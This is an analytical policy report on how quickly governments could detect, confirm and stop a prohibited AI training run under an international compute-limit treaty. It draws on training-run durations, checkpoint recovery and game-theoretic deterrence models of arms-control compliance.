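# Response Time to Violations of an AI Agreement: Which Responses Act Before the Training Run Ends

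## What has to happen between a confirmed violation and a stopped training run

An agreement to limit AI training would commit states to keep new AI models below an agreed size. Researchers have drafted several such agreements, mostly because they fear that people could lose control of a sufficiently capable system, or that one state could use it to dominate the others. This work deals more with how the parties would detect a violation than with how they would respond to it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the measures in eight proposals and acknowledged that their analysis ends once a violation is discovered. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how best to respond to violations among its questions for further work.

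Suppose a state has joined an agreement that bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A laboratory there, with its government's backing, begins a run that uses ten times the limit and will take about 100 days on 3,000 high-end chips. On day 30, another party's intelligence service picks up the first evidence. That party's government treats the violation as established on day 40, when about 60 days of training remain.

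### What a training run is

Current AI models consist mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. The weights start out more or less random, so the model at first produces nonsense. Training feeds examples through the model, measures the error in each output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. This whole process is called a training run. The resulting weights and the accompanying code are enough to run the model anywhere that has enough chips.

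Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used for training. A run's size is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. The limit in the opening case comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates halting the development of superintelligence. The treaty would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Other drafters set much higher limits, and Koopmanschap and Barten list prohibitions with thresholds of up to 10²⁷ FLOP, which the run in the example would not exceed.

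The arithmetic of the case is simple. Scher and colleagues rate Nvidia's H100 chip, the common yardstick, at 989 trillion operations per second. If 3,000 of them achieve 40 percent of that speed, which is an assumption, they perform about 10²³ operations a day. The run therefore passes the limit around day 10 and reaches 10²⁵ near day 100. (Real runs vary a good deal in length.)

During the run the laboratory regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the half-trained model from which an interrupted run can restart. By day 40 the latest checkpoint has already been trained with four times the permitted computation. If the responders disable the data centre but a copy of the checkpoint survives, the laboratory can resume the run elsewhere, and a second cluster of the same size would finish it in the remaining 60 days. With only 16 H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave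 unmonitored, the rest of the run would take about 30 years. An interrupted run therefore counts as stopped only while the violator lacks the chips to resume it.

Once training ends, the laboratory can use the model. Running a finished model is called inference, and it uses the same sorts of chips as training. Scher and colleagues insist on acting before a dangerous model exists because afterwards governments would have to control inference as well as training, and those controls would be more invasive.

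### From first evidence to idle chips

Detection occurs when a monitoring party first has evidence of a possible violation. In the example, this happens on day 30, and the evidence might be only an unexplained power load and an informant's report. Confirmation occurs when the responding government treats the violation as established. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls the checks between detection and confirmation secondary verification. These checks, such as sending inspectors or reading a facility's logs, cost more and are more reliable than the first alarm.

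More checking is not enough by itself, because somebody has to decide how much doubt is tolerable. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the 1963 test-ban talks, in which Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both figures were political judgements about acceptable uncertainty, not seismologists' estimates, and Daley expects the same contest over compute limits. Drafters can shorten the argument by agreeing on presumptions in advance. Scher and colleagues would presume that unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, which removes the dispute over intent. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that the parties could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate with verification, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

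Three further delays follow confirmation. Decision time runs from confirmation to an authorised response, and covers cabinet meetings, legal advice and calls to allies. Some safeguards lengthen it. For example, Baker and colleagues suggest that where a monitoring device can also switch chips off, several parties should have to approve its use. Implementation delay runs from authorisation until the response is carried out, for instance while officials draft an order and companies comply with it. Effect lag runs from then until the violator's program slows or stops. An export ban can take legal force overnight and still leave the 3,000 chips running, since the laboratory already owns them.

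Against these delays stands the response window, the time left in which a response can still prevent or offset the violator's gain. A response is timely if

decision time + implementation delay + effect lag < response window

with everything counted from confirmation. The idea has a Cold War ancestry. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of an AI pause between two powers, points to a 1989 American assessment of verification for START, the US–Soviet treaty on strategic arms. That assessment treated collecting information, judging the significance of cheating and having timely countermeasures as separate tasks. Gan's own condition is that detection delay plus implementation delay must be shorter than the time a secretly advancing rival needs to catch up. He counts from the start of the cheating and puts everything after the finding into one delay. Splitting that delay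 is worthwhile because governments would shorten its parts by different means: standing authority to act helps with the decision, and does nothing for a measure that works slowly.

The table applies the condition to the opening case. Its durations are hypothetical, and each row after the top one changes a single link.

| Variation | Confirmation | Decision time | Implementation delay | Effect lag | Response takes effect |
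|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All links quick | day 40 | 10 days | 5 days | 15 days | day 70 |
| Slow confirmation | day 90 | 10 days | 5 days | 15 days | day 120 |
| Slow decision | day 40 | 65 days | 5 days | 15 days | day 125 |
| Slow implementation | day 40 | 10 days | 70 days | 15 days | day 135 |
| Slow effect | day 40 | 10 days | 5 days | 90 days | day 145 |

Only the response in the top row takes effect before the training run ends on day 100. In the other rows, acting faster at the other steps cannot make up for the slow one. With a decision time of 65 days, even a switch that cut the power instantly would act five days after the model was finished. With an effect lag of 90 days, the response would be too late even if ministers decided within the hour. Slow confirmation uses up the time available for the later steps, so a violation confirmed on day 90 leaves only ten days for all of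 them.

The 60 days are uncertain, and most of the errors would leave less time to respond. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training produces particularly dangerous capabilities, so a checkpoint from day 80 might already give the violator what it wants. Once confronted, the violator knows it is short of time, and if it can add another 3,000 chips, the remaining 60 days shrink to about 30. Or it may halt the run, talk for a month, and resume from the checkpoint.

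The agreement's terms also affect how much time there is to respond. Scher and colleagues would let existing AI chips keep operating under supervision, and they report the objection that this makes breakout, a dash past the limit for a decisive advantage, too quick for others to stop. If the parties instead scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning to keep today's AI services and rely on strong verification and political will to make up for it, so their plan depends on a fast response.

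### Stopping, offsetting, punishing

So far the aim has been to stop the run, which has to happen before training ends or produces a checkpoint good enough to use, whichever comes first. Daley writes that a regime that discovers a prohibited run after the laboratory has trained and copied the model supplies "information, not a warning". Governments can also have other aims, which have different deadlines.

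One response is to offset the violator's gain. The responding state leaves the violator's run alone and resumes its own program, so that the forbidden model gives no lasting advantage. In Gan's model, a paused leader responds this way after a timely finding. The deadline for this response is the date on which the violator would catch up, which may fall well after day 100 if the responder was far ahead when it paused, or before day 100 if the two were level. The restarted program has its own effect lag, since new models take time to train.

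Offsetting is a remedy if the states signed mainly because each feared the other's advantage, since a second model restores the balance, but it makes things worse if they feared the model itself. In an illustrative example, Gan assumes a 20 percent chance of catastrophe when one country advances and 40 percent when both do. He still finds restarting worthwhile, because in his example the strategic position it recovers outweighs the added risk and expense. Scher and colleagues hold that a breakout to superintelligence by anyone, anywhere, must not happen even once, and by that standard only stopping the run counts as success.

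Punishment is meant to convince the violator, and other states tempted to cheat, that a violation isn't worthwhile. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) distinguished unintentional non-compliance, which raising the matter will usually resolve, from intentional non-compliance, where the other parties have to show the violator that it will lose more than it gains. They must do so without knowing how the violator weighed the gains and losses. Punishment does not have to take effect before the training run ends. A penalty that starts to hurt in a year would be too late to stop the run in the example, but it may deter a third country from committing the same violation. There is still a limit to how late a penalty can come, because a finished model could be valuable enough to make the penalty bearable, or powerful enough to let its owner resist it.

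*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous for everyone that, once political leaders understood this, the prospect of conflict might be enough to enforce an agreement. That may explain why states would comply, but it offers little help to governments that must respond to a confirmed violation. By then, the violating government has either not understood the danger or judged that the others will not fight, so the prospect of conflict has failed to deter it.

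### The available responses and the missing precedent

Besides resuming their own programs, the other parties have five broad kinds of response.

- Consultation means putting the evidence to the violator and asking for an explanation, an inspection or a halt.
- Sanctions and export controls deny the violator money, trade, or goods such as chips and the machines that make them.
- Cutting cloud or chip access removes computing capacity that the violator rents abroad, or disables chips it already holds, for example by revoking the offline licences (time-limited permissions stored on the chips) that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests as an enforcement tool.
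- Sabotage secretly damages the run, its data or its equipment, most plausibly through a cyberattack.
- Force destroys or seizes the data centre, or the power supply it depends on.

Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and escalate if necessary to other means of disrupting the work. Daley likewise wants the agreement to include graduated consequences from the start, such as enhanced inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access. Escalating gradually lowers the risk of overreaction but takes longer. If each step must fail before the next begins, the delays add up within the same 60 days, unless governments prepare the harsher measures while they try the milder ones. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown of a monitored facility as a reliable last resort because an operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point, but in the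 opening case the violator's government controls that point.

No agreement of this kind is in force. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". By November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent expected it to cover the testing of models before release and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks mentions this. None of these steps caps training. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's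 access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Because the United States already withholds chips in peacetime, it has fewer left to withhold as a penalty for a violation.

No limit on AI training is in force, so no government has ever confirmed a violation of one, and nobody has measured the full time from a confirmed violation to a stopped training run. Evidence on each step has to come from arms-control disputes, sanctions, commercial service cut-offs, sabotage and air strikes. The time governments take to decide is probably the most transferable, since much the same ministries and alliances would be deciding. The time a measure takes to work is less transferable. A slow measure has time to work against a weapons program that needs years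 of imported parts, but the laboratory in the opening case already has its chips installed and needs 60 more days of electricity.

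## How long a prohibited training run takes

The 100-day run in the opening case is about as long as the largest runs of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists 95 days for OpenAI's GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for xAI's Grok 3. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4 (3.5×10²⁶ FLOP against 2.1×10²⁵) in slightly less time, because xAI had more and faster chips. The response window therefore depends as much on the violator's chips as on the size of the prohibited model.

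### Trends in run length

Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Its researchers fitted an exponential trend to the training times of 38 models that were among the five largest by computation when they appeared. Repeating the fit on random resamples of the data gave a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Much of the growth seems to have come early. GPT-3 took 15 days to train in 2020 and Google's PaLM took 64 days in 2022, while most of the largest runs since GPT-4 have stayed near three months.

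Epoch expects the growth to end because very long runs waste money. The argument comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed budget and needs its model by date T. If it starts at date S, it can buy chips with a performance per dollar of H(S) = H₀e^(gS), where g is the yearly growth rate, and use them for a time T − S. Each dollar then buys H(S) × (T − S) of computation. A later start raises the first factor and lowers the second, and the product is largest when

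T − S = 1/g

Sevilla and colleagues put the growth rate for hardware at 0.281 a year, which gives an optimal run of about 3.6 years. Developers also gain by waiting for better algorithms, so the growth rate for algorithms is added to the rate for hardware. Epoch's newer estimates are that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, which correspond to growth rates of 0.30 and 1.10. The optimal run is then 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

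The model is open to several objections. New chips arrive in generations, usually a year or more apart, so a laboratory that postpones its run by two months will often end up with the same hardware. Chips also keep their value after a run, but the formula ignores their later use. Laboratories probably don't choose run lengths only to maximise computation per dollar, since they also want to avoid a late release. Sevilla and colleagues answer that this hardly matters, because laboratories far from the optimum will be outclassed by those near it. They concede that a laboratory renting a small part of a cloud provider's capacity has reason to wait and then train very briefly on many chips.

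The argument about competition applies to firms in a race but is weaker for a state cheating on an agreement. If the agreement froze algorithms, the formula would allow runs of more than three years, and if it froze chips as well, there would be no gain from waiting. A violator with few chips might accept a slow run if it expected to stay hidden, but one that expected discovery would want to finish quickly, even at a cost per FLOP that no company would accept.

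Two technical reports describe shorter runs. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs (AI chips). Two further phases took 69 and 25 hours. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success, then took about four weeks on 10,500 GPUs. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports 51 hours of overhead during pretraining on about 8,000 GPUs. This was 10 percent of the total time, which implies a run of about three weeks.

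Both models used far less training computation than the largest known run, Grok 4's, which took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. That is roughly 80 times the pretraining computation of Microsoft's model and 150 times that of Beam. Both would still break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and Beam would have crossed it within its first week if its training ran at an even pace.

### From chips and FLOP to days

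The length of a run follows from three properties of the cluster and the size of the job:

run time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful training computation. It is well below 100 percent because chips wait for data and for each other. With the opening case's figures for the H100, a rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 chips perform 4×10¹⁹ useful operations per second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The table also shows the time left if governments confirm the violation a quarter, half or nine tenths of the way through the run.

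| H100 chips | Size of run (FLOP) | Whole run | Left at 25% | Left at 50% | Left at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10²⁴ | 7 hours | 5 hours | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes |
| 100,000 | 10²⁵ | 2.9 days | 2.2 days | 1.4 days | 7 hours |
| 100,000 | 10²⁶ | 29 days | 22 days | 14 days | 2.9 days |
| 100,000 | 5×10²⁶ | 145 days | 109 days | 72 days | 14 days |
| 10,000 | 10²⁴ | 2.9 days | 2.2 days | 1.4 days | 7 hours |
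| 10,000 | 10²⁵ | 29 days | 22 days | 14 days | 2.9 days |
| 10,000 | 10²⁶ | 289 days | 217 days | 145 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 5×10²⁶ | 4 years | 3 years | 2 years | 145 days |

In the opening case, the fastest sequence took 30 days from confirmation to effect. For runs on 100,000 chips, a response that fast would be in time only for the largest run in the table, and only if confirmation came before about day 115. For runs on 10,000 chips, it would also be in time for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP if confirmation came at the halfway point, but it would be a day late if confirmation came when the run was 90 percent complete.

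No government will confirm a violation and respond within the seven hours shown in the table, so a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP can't be enforced during the run against an owner of 100,000 chips who wants to exceed it only slightly. But such an owner is unlikely to break a treaty for so little extra compute. The relevant time is the length of the run the owner intends, which responders will have to guess.

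The table assumes H100s running at 40 percent utilisation, but it also applies to the faster chips in the 2026 reports, which ran at lower utilisation. Reflection AI measured 18 to 21 percent during pretraining, and Microsoft AI measured about 20 percent. Both used chips with more than twice the rated speed of an H100. At 18 percent, each of Reflection's chips delivers about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the same as an H100 at 40 percent.

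Beam also provides a test of the formula. At the usual six operations per token for each active parameter (one used to process that token), its pretraining took 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, which the formula converts to 15.5 days. The run lasted 21.9 days, of which 77 percent, or 16.9 days, went into progress that the final model kept. The formula was therefore about right for the computing itself, and failures and other uses of the cluster added five days.

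Larger data centres will shorten these times. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-sized runs in a month, a total of nearly 5×10²⁶ FLOP, or about as much computation as Grok 4's training used. Lee expects another Fairwater site, in Wisconsin, to manage over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027, enough to match Grok 4's computation in about three days. These figures are for many runs in parallel. A single run spread over a whole site would lose some speed to communication and breakdowns, so three days is the violator's best case.

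### Work before and after the final run

A government that watches only the final run will see a small part of the project. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated what share of three companies' spending on research computing went into training released models. The share was 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. The rest went into experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because they use chips more efficiently than experiments do. The error margins are wide, particularly for MiniMax, where a single video model accounts for about 40 percent of the training estimate.

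The experiments let a laboratory make sure it has the algorithms right before it pays for a long run, as Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Microsoft AI tested its design choices on a "ladder" of eight model sizes, mostly with 100 to 200 tokens of text per active parameter. By the rule of six, all but the largest model would take less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, even at 200 tokens per parameter. The four smallest would each take less than 10²², the level at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. A violator could therefore do most of this preparation within the compute limits and start the prohibited run with a tested training recipe.

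After this preparation, a laboratory whose run is stopped still has the recipe, so a second attempt would need much less research than the first. If it can set its other research aside, it can also use the chips from its experiments to finish the final run sooner. If OpenAI had put its entire 2024 research budget into final training, at the same prices and efficiency, it could have paid for the year's final runs in about five weeks.

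Training also continues after pretraining. Beam's reinforcement learning used about twice as many chip-days as its pretraining, and the main stages together took nearly eight weeks. At xAI, the later stages also took weeks. IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites Elon Musk's statement in May that a base model had finished training and moved to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By 18 July the model was apparently in use as Grok 4.5.

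These later stages can give responders several more weeks if they learn of the violation only as pretraining ends. The stages may also be hard to speed up with extra chips, because some of the tasks take a long time to attempt. Half of Beam's attempts finished within about 12 minutes, but about one training step in five included an attempt that had taken over six hours. Reflection reduced the waiting by letting training continue while the slow attempts ran.

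A violator might also skip pretraining and apply a large amount of reinforcement learning to a model it already has. OpenAI moved partly in this direction with GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes GPT-5's lower training compute partly to OpenAI expanding the stages after pretraining, where extra compute brought better returns at the time. If a violator has a permitted base model, the whole prohibited run might last four weeks, the length of Beam's final stage.

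### When a checkpoint is good enough

A checkpoint becomes worth having once it outperforms the best model the violator already has. During pretraining that point is hard to locate. Microsoft AI describes how error falls with computation by the formula

L = A·C^(−α) + E

where L is the model's prediction error, C the computation spent, E a floor and A and α constants fitted to test runs. The curve flattens, so the second half of the computation reduces the error by less than the first half did. The formula compares separate runs of different sizes, which makes it only a rough guide to checkpoints within a single run. Besides, a model fresh from pretraining has broad knowledge but still needs to learn to reason at length and carry out tasks, so a violator with only a pretraining checkpoint still has weeks of work ahead.

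Checkpoints from the reinforcement-learning stage are usable much sooner. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, Beam scored 50.1 when 27 percent of the stage was complete and 57.9 at 83 percent. On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, it solved 35 percent of the tasks when 79 percent of the stage was complete and 41 percent at the end. Someone who seized or copied the model with a fifth of the stage left would have had most of its measured ability. If a violation is confirmed when this stage is 90 percent complete, stopping the run would therefore prevent very little further gain in ability.

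Deleting the latest checkpoint may not undo the reinforcement learning stage. When Microsoft AI's reinforcement learning broke down, the company trained an older checkpoint on about a million worked answers the model had produced earlier. This brought the older checkpoint up to the level the previous run had reached, and reinforcement learning could continue from there. A violator that keeps such answers and the base model can recover much of the lost progress.

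### How well runs survive interruption

Training runs often fail without outside interference. Meta reported in 2024 that Llama 3's training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, but that the chips still spent over 90 percent of the time training effectively. *GoCkpt* (2025) also cites the three-hour average.

Each interruption costs the work done since the last checkpoint plus the time to restart. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on faster recovery, writes the first part as the number of steps since the checkpoint multiplied by the time per step. If a run alternates between working and recovering, then

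share of time spent on progress = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + cost per failure)

With a failure every three hours and a cost of 20 minutes each, the run makes progress 90 percent of the time.

Newer measurements are in the same range. Beam's pretraining run recovered from failures 103 times. The median time from failure to the first new training step was under ten minutes, but the cluster then needed a while to return to full speed, and the total loss from a typical restart was about an hour. After engineers fixed the worst problems, 92 percent of the time in the last fifth of the run went to lasting progress. On a smaller cluster of 504 GPUs, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recorded an average loss of 0.98 hours per failure and a total of 22.6 hours over 55 days. Microsoft AI kept standby machines and saved checkpoints often, and it had to repeat 6.5 hours of computation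 in its entire pretraining run.

Using more chips causes more failures, which limits how much a violator can speed up a run. *FFTrainer* (2025) puts the typical time between failures of a single GPU at 80,000 to 100,000 hours. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every hour. If each failure stopped the whole run for an hour, the run would progress only half the time, and the 29 days in the table would become nearly two months. Methods such as those in *PHOENIX*, which swap in a spare machine without restarting the whole job, are designed to avoid most of that delay.

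A brief disruption achieves little for responders. Reflection had several power failures that made its entire fleet unusable, and it still finished the model. An operator that keeps its chips and its latest checkpoint loses the duration of the outage, perhaps an hour to restart, and any unsaved work, so ten days without electricity delay the model by about ten days. To halve the speed of a run that recovers in an hour, someone would have to interrupt it after every hour of work until the run ends. However, the measured failures were all accidents, and the operators had spare parts and help from their suppliers. A deliberate attack could target the checkpoints or destroy equipment that takes months to replace, and the failure records contain no recovery times for such damage.

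## Models of when a response is fast enough

A training run's length limits how long responders have to stop it, but it doesn't determine whether the prospect of their response would have deterred the violator from starting. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that the risk of detection deters a state from cheating only if the state fears consequences that outweigh its gains.

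Iklé took the argument further in a 1961 article, mainly about a proposed ban on nuclear tests. Roberts (2001) summarised and reassessed the article in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé considered four kinds of consequence. He expected little from world opinion, because the public soon forgets. The injured country might react politically, for example with sanctions, but he thought these would impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that a government might hold back to protect policies it cared about more. The injured country could also take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or it could go further and arm until the violator was worse off than if it had complied.

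Iklé doubted that restoration alone would deter cheating. A violator gains if it goes undetected, and if caught it only returns to where it would have been without an agreement. He described the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Measures beyond restoration deter better, but the injured country has to accept a heavier defence burden and a greater risk of an arms race.

Forty years later, Roberts found that governments had many more tools than Iklé had foreseen, including standing compliance commissions, multilateral sanctions and a formal role for the UN Security Council. He also found few cases of a violator returning to compliance without a change of regime. Restoration was sometimes unavailable. The United States, for example, gave up its biological weapons in 1969 and would not rebuild them to answer a Russian violation. Roberts also observed that treaty members who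 don't feel threatened by a violation may not help punish it. Middle Eastern states, for instance, showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear program.

### The leader's response and the follower's catch-up

Gan's November 2026 model of an AI pause quantifies restoration in Iklé's sense. A leading country and a follower about six months behind agree to stop advancing their AI systems for 36 months, while safety research continues and both keep adding chips. The follower then secretly resumes development. If the leader finds out in time, it restarts its own program.

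The follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research advances at a speed a, and knowledge spreading from the leader closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. If both are constant, a gap of size G shrinks by a + δG a month. Starting from a gap G₀, the follower draws level after

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

Knowledge spreading from the leader helps the follower less as the gap narrows, so closing the last part of the gap depends on the follower's own slower research. This is why the follower takes 12 months to close a six-month gap in Gan's main example, where spreading knowledge initially accounts for 81 percent of its progress.

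The leader keeps its lead if the detection and implementation delays together are shorter than this catch-up time. Findings in the model are public and always true, so detection and confirmation coincide. Suppose the follower needs 12 months and the leader discovers the program after nine. A government that restarts within two months is still slightly ahead, while one that takes four months has already lost its lead. (If the pause was due to end sooner, the leader restarts on schedule and the alarm matters less.)

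Better security, put in place before anyone cheats, could lengthen the window. Gan calculates that halving the rate at which knowledge spreads to the follower raises the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, and that cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5 months.

### Why a 32 percent chance of discovery can deter

To work out when a country gains by cheating, Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and a further 4 for strategic control, which the two share equally if both pause or both race. He multiplies these values by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, then subtracts 0.8 for development or 0.2 for pausing.

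| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| The country advances and its rival never responds | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| The country waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

After a timely finding, the leader gets 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so the follower has reason to believe the leader's threat to restart.

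The follower therefore compares a certain 2.5 with a gamble between 3.2 and 1.0. Let m be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce while a country is cheating, and let w be the response window in months. If findings come at random, the chance of none within the window is e^(−mw). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

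Subtracting 1.0 from both sides gives 1.5 ≥ 2.2 × e^(−mw), and therefore

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w

With a window of 12 months, the minimum rate is 0.0319 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. The chance of a finding within the window is 32 percent, so a breakout would succeed 68 percent of the time.

A chance of discovery as low as about 32% is enough to deter the follower because it has more to lose than to gain. Undetected cheating brings it 0.7 more than complying, while discovery leaves it 1.5 worse off, so at about 32% the expected gain and loss cancel out. Restoration deters here, despite Iklé's doubts, because both countries much prefer the pause to the race that would follow its collapse.

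Measures that go beyond restoration would lower the required chance further. If discovery left the follower with 0 instead of 1.0, a 22 percent chance would be enough, and the countries would need about a third less monitoring.

### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but both countries acquire more chips. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months, so a secret program that starts later catches up faster. The table shows the first two years of his example. The last column is the value of cooperation minus the cost of monitoring, and the alternative, a race, is worth 1.0.

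| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Average wait for a finding (months) | Value of cooperation after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 15 | 0.70 |

A response standard set at the start can therefore become too slow without anyone noticing. If the follower begins cheating after a year and the leader finds out ten months later, the follower will already have been ahead for more than a month. The same ten-month delay would have been short enough if the cheating had begun at the start.

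The agreement eventually fails because monitoring becomes too expensive. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, and in the example, monitoring that yields one finding per month costs each country 27, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings per month. Once the window falls below 6.89 months, that rate no longer deters a breakout. With an immediate response, the window reaches this point 18.9 months into the pause.

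Cooperation ends sooner when the leader takes longer to respond. It lasts until month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart after a finding, and until month 10.9 if it needs two, so each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months.

Cheaper monitoring would help more than a quicker response. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last to month 31.8 without a response delay and to month 25.4 with a two-month delay. If it cost twice as much, an agreement could not start.

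The window is also shorter between more equal rivals. A follower with as many chips as the leader would close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two countries start level, a cheater is ahead at once, and the response window depends on how large a lead is decisive. Gan calculates that cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if progress equal to the first 12 months of full-speed development is decisive, but isn't possible if six months' worth is enough.

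Gan cites Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) for the point that technological advances can make deterrence temporary. He adds a calculation of how quickly this happens when the cause is growing computing capacity.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The dates are uncertain by much more than a tenth of a month. Gan says he had no evidence to guide his values for survival and strategic control, and he took the 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2040 plan. The finding that growing capacity shortens the window holds for a wide range of inputs, but the figure of month 18.9 comes from one set of inputs.

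The payoffs assume that both governments take the danger seriously. If the follower's government instead saw no risk of catastrophe in any of the four outcomes, the same formulas would give it a payoff of 4.2 for a successful breakout, 2.8 for mutual restraint and 2.2 for a race. Deterring it would then require a 70 percent chance of discovery, and it would pay for less than a quarter of the monitoring needed. Such a government is close to Iklé's cheater, who loses little when the others go back to competing.

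A very high estimate of the danger causes a different problem, because the leader may no longer want to carry out its threat to race. The AI Futures Project's example puts the chance of catastrophe from unrestrained development at 75 percent. In Gan's simulation with that figure, a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, and a leader that discovers a breakout would rather keep waiting than join in. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough for the threat to become credible, and cooperation is then possible until month 10.4. When Gan lowers the 75 percent figure to 25, the leader is willing to race from the start of the pause, but cooperation adds so little value that it ends at month 0.1.

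The model is also useful only if overtaking the paused leader matters. Gan simulated a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader waits out the full 36 months. The follower passes the leader's frozen level but then stops benefiting from the leader's knowledge, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and, in month 39.6, is still the first to reach the final milestone, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Cheating does not help the follower reach the milestone first in this simulation, so the catch-up time is the right deadline only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because the follower can exploit it before anyone reaches the milestone.

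Other simplifications make responding look easier than it would be. In the model, a restart one day before the follower catches up recovers as much as a restart 11 months earlier. In practice, the late responder would have almost no margin for a slow start. The model also leaves out allies and false findings, and once the follower has started cheating, it can't stop, hide its program again or bargain.

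### Earlier models of timely inspection

The comparison of payoffs is older than the AI literature. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, worked at a US nuclear weapons laboratory and studied short-notice inspections under START. Let x be the chance that the other side detects a violation and responds, and let y be the chance that it leaves a compliant country alone. The country complies if

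y × V(accepted compliance) + (1 − y) × V(false accusation) > x × V(challenged evasion) + (1 − x) × V(undetected evasion)

where V is the value of each outcome to that country. If false accusations never happen, y equals 1 and the condition is the same as Gan's comparison of 2.5 with a gamble between 1.0 and 3.2. False accusations make complying less attractive, so deterrence then needs a higher chance of catching real violations.

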